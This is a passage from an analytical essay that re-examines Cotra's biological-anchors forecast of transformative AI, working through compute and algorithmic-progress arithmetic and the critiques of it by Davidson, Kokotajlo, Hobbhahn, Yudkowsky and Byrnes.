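| Change to the third scenario | Short horizon | Genome | Medium horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Growth slows in mid-2028 instead of mid-2030 | 2027 | 2030 | 2032 |
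| Computation gets no cheaper after 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Algorithms improve at half the rate | 2029 | 2035 | Not by 2036 |
| Algorithmic gains stop at Cotra's ceilings | 2029 | Not by 2036 | Not by 2036 |

If algorithmic progress is half as fast, every gain takes twice as long. Threefold progress a year becomes 1.7-fold, about the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, and the gain from 2020 to 2025 shrinks from 243-fold to 16-fold. Over the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, the gain shrinks from 43-million-fold to about 6,600-fold. Those two gains differ by a larger factor than the short- and medium-horizon medians do.

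Halving the rate has less effect without the slowdown in 2030. Effective compute still grows 6.2-fold a year and passes the medium-horizon median in 2033, but it no longer reaches the long-horizon median by 2036.

The ceilings matter even more than the rate. Cotra set them at 100-fold for the two aggressive anchors, 1,000-fold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and 10,000-fold for the long-horizon anchor. Hadshar quotes her reason for the differences, which is that if a transformative model needs very little computation to begin with, there should be less room to reduce it further. At threefold progress a year, the gain since 2020 passes 1,000-fold in 2026. If it stopped there for the medium-horizon anchor, the 2036 run would have 2.3 × 10^33 effective FLOP, less than a tenth of that anchor's median. The third scenario would then reach only the same two anchors as Cotra's original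 inputs, although it would reach the short-horizon anchor six years earlier.

If the largest training run of 2036 uses 2.3 × 10^30 physical FLOP, reaching the short-horizon median requires algorithmic progress since 2020 of only about fourfold in total. The medium-horizon median requires a 13,000-fold gain over the same period, or an average of 1.8-fold a year. The long-horizon median requires about threefold progress every year for 16 years, and all of it must apply to tasks on which a model has to work for weeks or longer before it learns anything.

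So the result for the short-horizon anchor hardly depends on whether the measurements of algorithmic progress apply to a transformative model, but the result for the medium-horizon anchor depends on it heavily. An average of 1.8-fold a year is below the central estimate for frontier language models but well above the 1.4-fold that Cotra assumed, and the evidence comes mostly from text prediction and short tests. The 2030 crossing is therefore much less certain than the 2027 one.

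An error in the required compute also shifts the crossing date more when growth is slow. If Cotra's medium-horizon median is ten times too low, the crossing comes about one year later with 10.7-fold annual growth, almost two years later with 3.6-fold growth, and about two and a half years later at the growth rate her inputs imply for this anchor.

### Later attempts to correct the forecast

In 2023, Tom Davidson published Takeoff Speeds, a model that builds on Cotra's approach. Cotra compares affordable computation with a single requirement, while Davidson assumes that AI takes over economic tasks gradually as effective compute grows, and that systems able to do some of the research on chips and algorithms speed up the rest of that research. His central estimate is that an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that can perform 20% of them,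 weighted by economic value. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published the main retrospective of Cotra's forecast in February 2026. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, and reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year but that it grew 10.7-fold. He writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the corrected numbers.

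Crox's report card appears to be the post *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), whose figures differ somewhat. It puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model, and gives around 2040 as that model's date for full economic automation. Cotra's inputs from 2025 onwards also imply growth of about 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year, depending on the anchor. Alexander's 3.6 is the same number he gives for growth in physical computation alone, so he may have mixed up two figures. If so, the forecasts were further off than he suggests.

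More importantly, the model in *Takeoff speeds update* reaches 2030 through two changes, and Alexander presents the new date as the result of only one, correcting the growth rates. Epoch AI's trends alone move full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The remaining years come from reducing the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

The post bases that reduction on existing systems. It estimates that the best models of late 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP, partly by using the prices companies charge for access as a clue to model size. It then assumes that these models could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so full automation should need a little over five orders of magnitude more than those systems had. This change alone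 gives a date of 2032. Both changes together give late 2028, and the post's final estimate, after considering slower and faster scenarios, is around 2030.

The 2.5% is a guess. *Takeoff speeds update* supports it with tests in which AI agents matched human researchers working for about four hours, but says that the share of automatable tasks is hard to determine empirically and that using 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially. It also describes the second change as more debatable than the first. The most secure part of the recalculation therefore gives 2034, which is before 2036 but four years later than the date Alexander quotes.

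Full automation arrives in 2035 or 2036 even in the post's slower scenario, which combines several unfavourable assumptions. It assumes that existing systems can automate only 1% of research tasks, that the distance to full automation is eight orders of magnitude, and that physical computation and algorithms each eventually improve only 1.5-fold a year. In the fast scenario, full automation arrives by the end of 2026, less than three months from now.

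Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. The arithmetic supports this only if her ceilings on that progress are also removed. Replacing her rates with threefold yearly progress, while keeping her spending and price forecasts, moves the medium-horizon date from the early 2040s to 2032, but it requires a gain of more than 500,000-fold by then, which exceeds her ceilings.

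Nobody has built a transformative system yet to check the corrected forecast against, and Alexander judges its date of 2030 by its agreement with what people in the field now expect. The trends in computation and algorithms behind the forecast have also shaped those expectations, so the agreement is weak evidence that the date is right.

### Moore's law and false precision

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, objected that the model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the decades-long trend of fitting more transistors onto chips, which has made computation steadily cheaper. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any finite requirement becomes affordable, however strange the reasoning behind it.

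Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is useful because it calculates a date given those assumptions. This is true, but chip prices are far more likely to start falling more slowly than a meteor is to strike, so the forecast's dependence on prices needs checking.

Falling computation prices matter much more for late dates than for 2036. Between 2025 and 2036, they provide less than a third of the growth in effective compute that Cotra's inputs imply for the medium-horizon anchor. By 2100, spending and algorithmic gains have long since reached the ceilings she set, and falling prices account for about half of the total growth. In the third scenario, stopping all price improvement after 2025 delays the medium-horizon crossing by only three years. But with Cotra's original inputs, affordable computation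 would then not reach even the short-horizon anchor by 2036, so nostalgebraist's objection was stronger against her published forecast than against an updated version.

He also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks this is the better criticism because that input has turned out to matter most.

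Hobbhahn's objection to fixed rates in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) also matters for 2036. Under Cotra's spending and price forecasts, the medium-horizon anchor is affordable by 2036 only if algorithms improve about twofold a year. She assumed 1.4-fold a year and a ceiling, so that anchor contributed very little to her 17% probability for 2036. The anchor has a weight of 30%, and reaching its median counts for half of that weight. If she had given a one-in-four chance to progress of at least twofold a year without a ceiling, this alone would have added roughly four percentage points.

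In Cotra's defence, she published an aggressive and a conservative version, and a spreadsheet in which readers could change every input, including the rate of algorithmic progress. But the separate versions did not widen the range of dates in her best guess, which is the version people quoted. Alexander points out that the best guess gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many people now expect.

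More uncertainty makes late dates more likely as well as early ones. Hobbhahn thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040, but his personal estimate gave more weight to late dates than his other versions did, to allow for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unforeseen events. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that the model has far more adjustable inputs than simple extrapolations such as Ray Kurzweil's graphs, and is too weak on its own to support strong conclusions about dates.

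### Why an affordable run is not yet a transformative system

The dates above are when a developer could afford a certain amount of computation. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model goes further and treats transformative AI as achieved once effective compute exceeds the requirement. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that, with its default inputs, the model gives a median date of 2036 and a 70% probability by 2050. The defaults simply extrapolate past trends and do not represent the considered views of Epoch AI's staff.

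Training runs may already have met the lifetime anchor's requirement without producing transformative AI. If threefold algorithmic progress applies to the anchor, the largest runs passed its median by 2025 and, on current trends, would now be about 200 times that median. Yet the world economy isn't growing ten times faster. The anchor may be too low, or much of the algorithmic progress may not carry over to a transformative task. AI systems may also be able to do more than firms have learned to use, though a gap that large would be surprising.

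A similar result in 2027 would count against the short-horizon anchor, but less strongly, because the anchor's distribution is wide. Even if the anchor were correct, a run using the median amount of computation would fail half the time. A large enough run also wouldn't by itself test the medium-horizon anchor, which assumes training with much longer horizons. A developer could use 3 × 10^34 effective FLOP to train a model to predict text, without any long-horizon training.

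Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament distinguished between affordable computation and its effects. According to Hadshar, putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model gives a 60% probability that the computation for a transformative model is affordable by 2100. Yet their median probability that economic growth would exceed 15% by then was 2.75%, and the tournament's experts gave 19%. Cotra's definition sets a higher bar, requiring growth of about 30%. The superforecasters badly underestimated spending on AI, so their scepticism about growth may be wrong too.

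The recalculated date of 2030 also leaves a gap between what AI could do and the effect it has had. In Davidson's model, an AI can automate a task if adopting it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year by prioritising them, whether or not they have done so. *Takeoff speeds update* adds that the model delays production of new hardware designs by a year but includes no delay for training and deploying AI systems, which probably makes the final stages too fast.

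Governments could also intervene. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that her report did not model outside events that might halt AI research. If regulation delayed progress by 20 years, a forecast that left out that possibility would look bad in hindsight, even if its estimates of computation were correct.

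## Why some researchers think smaller training runs are enough

Some researchers who think Cotra's requirements are too high accept her method but change one or more of its inputs, which gives a new probability for 2036. Others reject the method because they don't think the computation performed by brains or by evolution is a useful guide to AI, so they have to estimate the probability another way.

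### A trillion times more computation

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; OOMs are orders of magnitude), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who was studying AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, framed the disagreement as a thought experiment. Suppose that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, while researchers kept the ideas they actually had. By 2020, companies that in reality used about 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar or GPT-3 would have used 10^35 FLOP on their largest models. Kokotajlo asked how likely it is that the result would have been transformative.

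This amounts to asking how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods. Cotra's median requirement is close to 10^35, so her answer is about 50%. Kokotajlo's answer is 90%, and he would say 99% if he went only by his own reasoning and ignored the fact that other people disagree. He had five projects in mind:

- **OmegaStar** is AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, which makes it about the size of a human brain. It learns to play all 30,000 games in the Steam online store and to predict text, images and video.
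- **Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model that has over 500,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3. People then combine many calls to the model into "bureaucracies", in which some calls split up a task, others do the parts and others put the results together. An automated contest keeps the bureaucracies that work best.
- **Crystal Nights** reruns evolution in a simulated world. It takes shortcuts, such as starting with large-brained land animals and breeding them for intelligence.
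- **Skunkworks** automates engineering. Software generates designs, tests them in very detailed simulations and improves the best ones, much as an evolutionary program once designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft.
- **Neuromorph** simulates realistic neurons, arranged as in a brain scan, and searches for versions that learn.

The table compares these projects with what a budget a million times smaller would allow. Kokotajlo did not describe smaller versions, so the right-hand column comes from simple arithmetic.

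| Project | With 10^35 FLOP | With 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A brain-sized model trained on 30,000 games | About a tenth of the training for one game |
| Amp(GPT-7) | 10^17 parameters and 10^17 data points | About 10^14 of each |
| Crystal Nights | Has to be a million times as efficient as evolution | Has to be a trillion times as efficient |
| Skunkworks | A million times more detail, and a million designs per problem | Either the detail or the million designs |
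| Neuromorph | 10 billion simulated brain-years | 10,000 simulated brain-years |

The smaller compute budget weakens the language model project least. With 10^29 FLOP, the model would still have about a third as many parameters as Cotra assumed for a transformative model. The projects that rely on a huge blind search lose most of their appeal.

Kokotajlo explained in the comments that he deliberately chose twelve orders of magnitude more compute instead of six because he was uneasy about publishing sketches of general AI. That leaves a gap in the argument for 2036. If algorithms have improved threefold a year and the gains apply to a transformative model, effective compute passes 10^35 FLOP in about 2031, the level Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance of being enough. But Cotra's own inputs give only 10^31 to 10^32 effective FLOP in 2036. To get an early date from those inputs, we must also assume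 that six or eight orders of magnitude have a sizeable chance of being enough.

### From twelve orders of magnitude to six

How large that chance is depends on how the 90% is distributed between 10^23 and 10^35 FLOP:

| Distribution of the 90% | Enough at 10^29 | Enough at 10^31 | Enough at 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| In the same proportions as Cotra's distribution | About 13% | About 31% | 90% |
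| Each order of magnitude twice as likely as the one below it | 1% | 6% | 90% |

The even distribution puts 7.5% on each order of magnitude, so six of them add up to 45%.

The middle row uses Kokotajlo's method, which keeps the shape of Cotra's distribution below 10^35 and scales it up until the probabilities there add up to the chosen total. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies every probability below 10^35 by 1.8, so her 17% for 2036 becomes 31%. (The 13% at 10^29 assumes that about 7% of her distribution lies below that point, counting two thirds of the lifetime anchor and a sixth of the short-horizon anchor.) In Kokotajlo's example, answering 80% instead of 50% moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2040. He thought the method understated the effect, because it leaves an abrupt drop in probability at 10^35, where a sensible distribution would taper off.

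Scaling everything up equally is correct if one has learned only that the requirement is below 10^35. But the five projects provide more specific evidence because they need budgets of about 10^35. Somebody who used to think the requirement was 10^38 might now put it at 10^34 or 10^35 and still see little reason to consider 10^29. That person's view looks like the last row of the table. Kokotajlo's 90% therefore can't establish a good chance at six orders of magnitude without a separate argument that the smaller versions would work.

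*Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* objects that the argument matters only if compute could soon increase by twelve orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't believe it would. He was estimating how much compute transformative AI would require, and Cotra's forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms would show when that much would be available. He was confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if six orders of magnitude were enough, and thought this was probably true of eight as well. With threefold algorithmic progress, growth since then has been fast enough to reach both levels before 2030, as the largest training runs passed six orders of magnitude in 2025 and will pass eight in 2027.

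### Whether the five projects would work

Kokotajlo describes how each system would be trained but mostly leaves the reader to judge what it could do. He acknowledged this and said the fuller argument was to look at how performance had improved with scale and imagine the trend continuing. His examples use enormous numbers, but a reader has no way to tell what 50,000 generations of competing bureaucracies would achieve compared with 500.

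The compute estimate for that contest was also wrong. One commenter on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* noticed that Kokotajlo had counted each call to the language model as a single token, when a useful call might take a thousand or more. He had also used the compute needed per token for training, which is higher than the compute needed to run the model. With both corrections and a thousand tokens per call, 10^35 FLOP is enough for about 100 generations instead of 50,000. Kokotajlo accepted the correction.

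Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Neuromorph by applying it to the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Running 100 generations of 100 worms for one simulated day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP at Kokotajlo's figure of 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron. Shah estimated that this would cost $3. If the method could produce something as impressive as a human, he would expect somebody to have already used it to produce a worm.

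Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than people are. A worm's genes can specify each of its 302 neurons, whereas the human genome is far too small to do this for a whole brain, which must rely on repeated patterns and learning. Shah thought this was possible but pointed out that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the weakest of the five, though he still gave it a better than even chance. Shah's general view was closer to Cotra's. He thought that people don't usually design things much better than evolution does, and that matching the brain with current technology might well take more than 10^35 FLOP.

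After talking to sceptics, Kokotajlo added that the trend in language models might break. He put the chance of a break within the next six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%, and thought Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail if it did. Since then, the physical computation used in the largest known training run has grown by nearly four of those six orders of magnitude, and language models have kept improving. This makes his language-model example more credible than it was in 2021, but does little to support his other four examples.

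### More weight on the cheap anchors

The technical reviewers Karnofsky mentioned made a simpler change: they gave more weight to the low anchors. Cotra's report describes similar views among Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, some of whom regarded her probabilities as low-end estimates. They were also more confident than she was that someone would find a cheaper route than the one she modelled.

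If such a reviewer moved 20 percentage points of weight from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor and changed nothing else, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 would rise from 17% to a little over 25%. With Cotra's inputs, about half of the short-horizon anchor's weight counts towards that probability, and very little of the medium-horizon anchor's does.

This change makes sense only if a model can learn most of what it needs for long, valuable tasks by training on short ones. Otherwise, the model described by the short-horizon anchor would be affordable to train but unable to do those tasks.

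### Hobbhahn's smaller model

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn published his changes to Cotra's inputs. His best guess was that the computation for a transformative model would become available around 2036, 16 years earlier than in Cotra's version.

| Input or result | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second for a transformative model | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
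| Time for FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| 10% probability that the computation is available | About 2032 | About 2025 |
| 50% probability | About 2052 | About 2036 |

The smaller model matters most. It is about 30 times smaller than Cotra's and needs less data, which reduces the medium-horizon median roughly 500-fold, from 3 × 10^34 to about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. With Cotra's other inputs, the largest training run of 2036 falls short of the original median by a factor of 300, so this change alone closes the gap.

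Hobbhahn expects faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, which cuts the compute required under the medium-horizon anchor by a further factor of about 8 by 2036. That wouldn't close the gap on its own. The change matters more for the short-horizon anchor, for which Cotra had assumed even slower progress. His new weights also help, mainly because they take most of the weight off the evolution and genome anchors. His price forecast is slightly more pessimistic than hers, which has the opposite effect.

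So his result depends heavily on whether a transformative model can use less computation per second than a brain. One commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that it might, citing Hoffmann and colleagues. An animal can't easily double the experience it learns from, since it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have produced larger brains than would be efficient for a developer, who can collect more data. On this view, a smaller model trained on more data could match a person.

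Another commenter replied that this saves little training computation, because the smaller model has to train longer. The larger model would also learn faster from new experience, which might be much of what people mean by intelligence. We can't tell from either argument how large the model would have to be.

Hobbhahn's rates of algorithmic progress have held up better than Cotra's. His are 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, and Astral Codex Ten now puts the actual rate at threefold. Someone who accepts the higher rate and doesn't impose Cotra's ceilings can forecast that training runs will reach the medium-horizon anchor before 2036, without assuming Hobbhahn's smaller model. The best-supported of his changes was therefore too small, and the one that most affected his result is still a matter of judgement.

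His date is also for when the computation becomes available. He guessed that it could take up to four more years to engineer and train the system and for it to have a transformative effect, so a median of 2036 for computation could mean a transformative effect in 2040.

### Cotra lowers the bar

In August 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median estimate from about 2050 to about 2040. She described the change in probability as a likelihood ratio of three, meaning that what she had learned and thought through since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

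Her most important reason was that she had changed her mind about what the first transformative system would have to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. In the *Two-year update* she argues that automating most of machine learning research and engineering might be enough. If people alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Those systems can be much narrower than the AI scientist they help build.

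Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Cotra also thought AI development was unusually suitable for short-horizon training. Developers have huge amounts of code to train on, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and failed experiments behind the result. AI systems could also try many small changes to a model's design or training method and keep the ones that work.

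In 2020 she expected that a transformative model would need long-horizon training to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. By 2022 she saw little evidence that this kind of training had become cheaper, but she had decided that the first transformative models might not need it. This was because a coding model that learns inefficiently, from a vast amount of material similar to the work it will do, could still speed up AI research, and more efficient learners could follow.

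She also gave significant weight to a new anchor for a brain-sized language model. This anchor is at the bottom of the short-horizon band, at about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP, which effective compute would pass in early 2027 on current trends. It allows for some reinforcement learning, provided the reinforcement learning needs far less data than the original training.

She gave only about a 15% chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion. Her revision raises the probability that short-horizon training is enough, but those runs are still large.

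Several commenters disputed the step from automated research to rapid progress. One pointed out that two of the benchmark results that had impressed Cotra came from fairly simple techniques and a lot of computation, so replacing the human researchers would not have removed the main constraint. Another accepted that systems could find small improvements by brute force but doubted that this would produce a new learning algorithm. *Two-year update* came out before anyone had seen much automated research, and Cotra gave no measurement of how far it would go. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* disputes a later step, from automated AI research to rapid progress in everything else.

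Part of the increase had other causes: deep learning had not stalled, computation was cheaper than she had assumed, and commercial success might attract more research funding. She was also surprised that companies had not made more money from language models, which was a reason against the increase. That reason no longer applies now that OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of over $100 billion.

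Cotra's new probabilities also rose steeply until 2040 and then much more slowly, and some commenters found the slowdown strange. She explained that spending on large models was growing quickly from a low base and couldn't keep growing that fast for long. If that growth ended without transformative AI, each further year would add less computation and therefore less probability. Her 35% estimate thus depends partly on the rapid growth in spending.

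Cotra worried that she was changing her mind too slowly in order to look consistent. But she also said that most of her social circle expected AI soon, and that she often heard that her timelines were too long and rarely that they were too short. Her revision is valuable mainly for its argument about AI research, which other people can check more easily than the new percentage.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

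Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the approach altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. In each one, a forecaster derives a date for human-level AI from some quantity in biology, and Yudkowsky objects that machines will use that quantity differently. In the first, set in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicts human-level AI by about 2010.

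One of his examples is electric power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will match people once computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks the same is true of computation. Evolution found brains by blind trial and error, while researchers can understand a problem and design a solution, so the amount of computation evolution used doesn't show how much researchers will need. He didn't expect anyone to build general AI by training a 300-trillion-parameter model with 2020 methods. He thought they would use some other method, whose requirements Cotra had no way to estimate.

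If the method gives no information, the true requirement could be higher or lower than her number. Yudkowsky's belief in early dates comes from his own view that the brain is a very inefficient design and good software could do far better. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reports in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* that Yudkowsky claims human-level AI needs "ridiculously little compute". Yudkowsky has given few dates, but Scott Alexander mentions in *Biological Anchors* (2022) a bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030, which Yudkowsky didn't mean entirely seriously.

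Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the report's purpose. Cotra had estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, while allowing that someone might find a cheaper one first. She had not assumed that transformative AI would come from the methods of 2020. This makes her median something like a soft upper bound.

He also defended computation as a measure. He argued that AI had more or less steadily improved as it used more computation, and had learned to see and recognise speech at about the time its computation approached the brain's. If power use had a similar record, he would take a forecast based on watts seriously too. He thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so evolution's total was a relevant upper limit even if nobody would ever need that much.

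An upper bound on training compute is only useful if training at that scale would work at all, and this is the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender for transformative AI. Later models have gone well beyond GPT-4, but they also use reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, so they aren't a clean test of Yudkowsky's claim. They fit Karnofsky's view better, since developers made them by modifying and extending the same basic design.

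Yudkowsky also mocked the date by citing "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always expect strong AI in 30 years. Cotra's 2020 report fit the rule, with a median of about 2050. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years away, and that other readers of the report had medians of 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of roughly 2010 to 2020, arguing that it was rather good if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2040.

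### A learner that works like the brain

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes considers what would happen if researchers worked out how the brain learns and wrote a program that learns the same way. Such a program would need about as much experience as a person does, so the right anchor would be the lifetime anchor, which gives the lowest compute estimate of Cotra's six.

Byrnes's preferred upper bound for the brain is 10^14 FLOP per second, which adds up to 10^23 FLOP over a lifetime, about as much as GPT-3's training run. A training run of that size would cost about $50,000 at 2026 prices, and a hundred H100s could finish it in a month. Even with Cotra's thousandfold adjustment, the run would take 10^26 FLOP and cost about $50 million.

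Byrnes disagrees with Cotra that the large data requirements of existing models count against this anchor, because those requirements come from today's learning algorithms and his scenario assumes a different one. He also disagrees with her ruling out very small compute requirements, because nobody could have succeeded with so little computation without knowing that algorithm.

People may also learn from more data than comparisons with language models usually assume. A commenter on *Two-year update* estimated that the senses deliver about a million bits per second, or 10^15 bits in 30 years. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens contain at most about 6 × 10^12 bits. If all sensory data counted equally, a 30-year-old would have learned from over a hundred times as much data as GPT-3. But the commenter thought most of the sensory data was redundant, and pointed to Helen Keller, who became a writer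 despite losing her sight and hearing as a small child.

Others suspect evolution has done much of the training in advance. The genome is too small to store the strength of every synapse, but it could contain a very good learning algorithm and some useful instincts, and researchers might be missing these.

If a brain-like program needs so little computation, Byrnes's explanation for why nobody has written one has to be that the brain is hard to understand, which buying more chips doesn't solve. Also, relatively few people are looking for such a program, because most of the money in AI goes to scaling up existing methods. Shah's worm example shows that researchers can have enough computation and a map of the neurons and still achieve little.

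A less favourable explanation is that no large secret remains. Beren Millidge has written that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the secrets of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of its learning. If so, the gap between people and models comes from other things, and a brain-like algorithm might save much less computation than Byrnes expects. A former neuroscientist who commented on Kokotajlo's post was more hopeful, and expected simplified brain models such as Nengo to become impressive if they had as much computation as GPT-3. Shah looked at Nengo briefly and couldn't see what it did that ordinary neural networks could not.

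The first human-level systems might also waste computation. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* considers the possibility that they will barely run on the largest clusters in the world, even if later ones run on a single chip. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the opposite possibility, the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team with very little computation goes from an unimpressive system to a superhuman one within weeks or months. He considers this scenario much more likely than most AI safety researchers do.

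### Why cheap success has not appeared

If a small training run were enough, somebody should already have trained a transformative model. This objection is the reason for Cotra's truncation, and everyone who argues for a low compute requirement has to answer it.

The objection has only a modest effect on Kokotajlo's argument. The even distribution puts 7.5% on each of the twelve orders of magnitude and 10% above them. If existing runs have ruled out everything below 10^29, 45% remains below 10^35 and 10% above it, so the probability that 10^35 is enough falls from 90% to 82%. The chance that the requirement lies in the next two orders of magnitude rises from 15% to 27%. Kokotajlo could also reply that nobody has used 10^29 effective FLOP on anything like his five projects except the language model, and that this figure relies on algorithmic gains that may not apply.

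Hobbhahn's inputs are easier to challenge with current evidence. His smaller model reduces the short-horizon median to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and the largest training runs of 2026 have probably exceeded that median even at his slower rate of algorithmic progress. He can answer that half of the distribution lies above the median and that transformative effects may take up to four years to appear, but each year without them makes it less likely that such a small model is enough.

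The absence of a transformative model so far is easier for Cotra and the technical reviewers to explain, because their case relies mostly on training runs of 10^30 to 10^31 effective FLOP, which nobody is known to have completed. That explanation will stop working over the next few years if effective compute keeps growing.

Yudkowsky and Byrnes think developers lack the right idea and that larger runs won't supply it. This view can explain any number of failures, but it means they can't use trends in computation to help predict a date. If somebody has a 2% chance of finding the right algorithm each year, the chance by 2036 is about 18%, and at 0.2% a year it is about 2%. Neither of them offers a way to measure which rate is closer to the truth.

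## Whether training on short tasks yields the ability to do long ones

The effective horizon length changes Cotra's compute requirement more than any other input does. The median requirement is 10^31 FLOP for the short-horizon anchor and 10^38 FLOP for the long-horizon anchor. Some researchers persuaded Karnofsky that the low estimates deserve more weight, but they are right about the short-horizon anchor only if developers can keep the effective horizon short.

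Training a model on longer tasks can take far more compute. The model might answer customers' questions and get a rating after each reply, which takes it 30 subjective seconds to write. Or it might spend a subjective year trying to prove a theorem before a mathematician judges the attempt. Either way, each attempt gives the developer roughly one signal about whether to make that kind of behaviour more or less likely. By Cotra's formula, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 of these signals. Collecting them takes 2 × 10^32 FLOP if each requires 30 seconds of experience and 2 × 10^38 FLOP if each requires a year, a million times as much.

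Training on year-long tasks would also be slow. Even if the model ran a thousand times faster than a person, each attempt would take nearly nine hours, and the developer could adjust the parameters only after that attempt finished.

### Why learning ability might need long training

Cotra's case for long horizons starts with how inefficiently models learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. Researchers have used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted they would soon replace it with a method that learns as quickly as people do.

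Researchers could instead use SGD to find a model that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar. Dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or find explosives, although their wild ancestors did neither. Cotra thinks natural selection shaped this general ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. She takes the length of a generation as her starting point for the horizon.

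She thought a transformative model would need this ability because it would keep encountering things not in its training data. To speed up economic growth tenfold, it would have to learn a wide range of jobs as it went along, or do the hardest parts of research in fields changing too fast for people to help it keep up.

One way to train such a model would be to put many copies of it in a detailed simulated world, where they would compete and cooperate for subjective years at a time. OpenAI tried this on a very small scale with a game of hide-and-seek, in which teams of agents discovered strategies that nobody had taught them.

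The comparison with evolution is weaker evidence about how long training tasks need to be than about the value of learning ability. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, so it yields roughly one result per lifetime, even if an animal's first week would reveal a lot about its ability to learn. But developers can test a model whenever they like.

### How developers might shorten the horizon

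Cotra also gave several reasons why a transformative model might need only much shorter horizons. The model can imitate experts, or people can reward it for early steps that they know will help later. Such feedback takes especially little human effort if judging work is easier than doing it, because a modest number of human ratings is then enough to train a small model to score a far larger number of attempts.

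Developers can also train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, have it string many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train it to reach that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successors learned board games this way, by searching through many possible continuations and then learning to pick the move the search favoured.

Some short skills may carry over to longer tasks. A large enough model trained on arithmetic with numbers of increasing length will probably learn the rules, which also work for numbers longer than any it has seen.

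Long skills may also need few examples. Cotra imagines a simulated creature that has to learn to control a complicated body and also has to discover that it gets a reward if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Controlling the body is hard, but the feedback is immediate. Walking left takes a long time to pay off but is a very simple thing to learn. If the creature needs N short signals and M long ones, the average horizon is

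**(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).**

With a million short signals and a hundred long ones, the average is about two steps.

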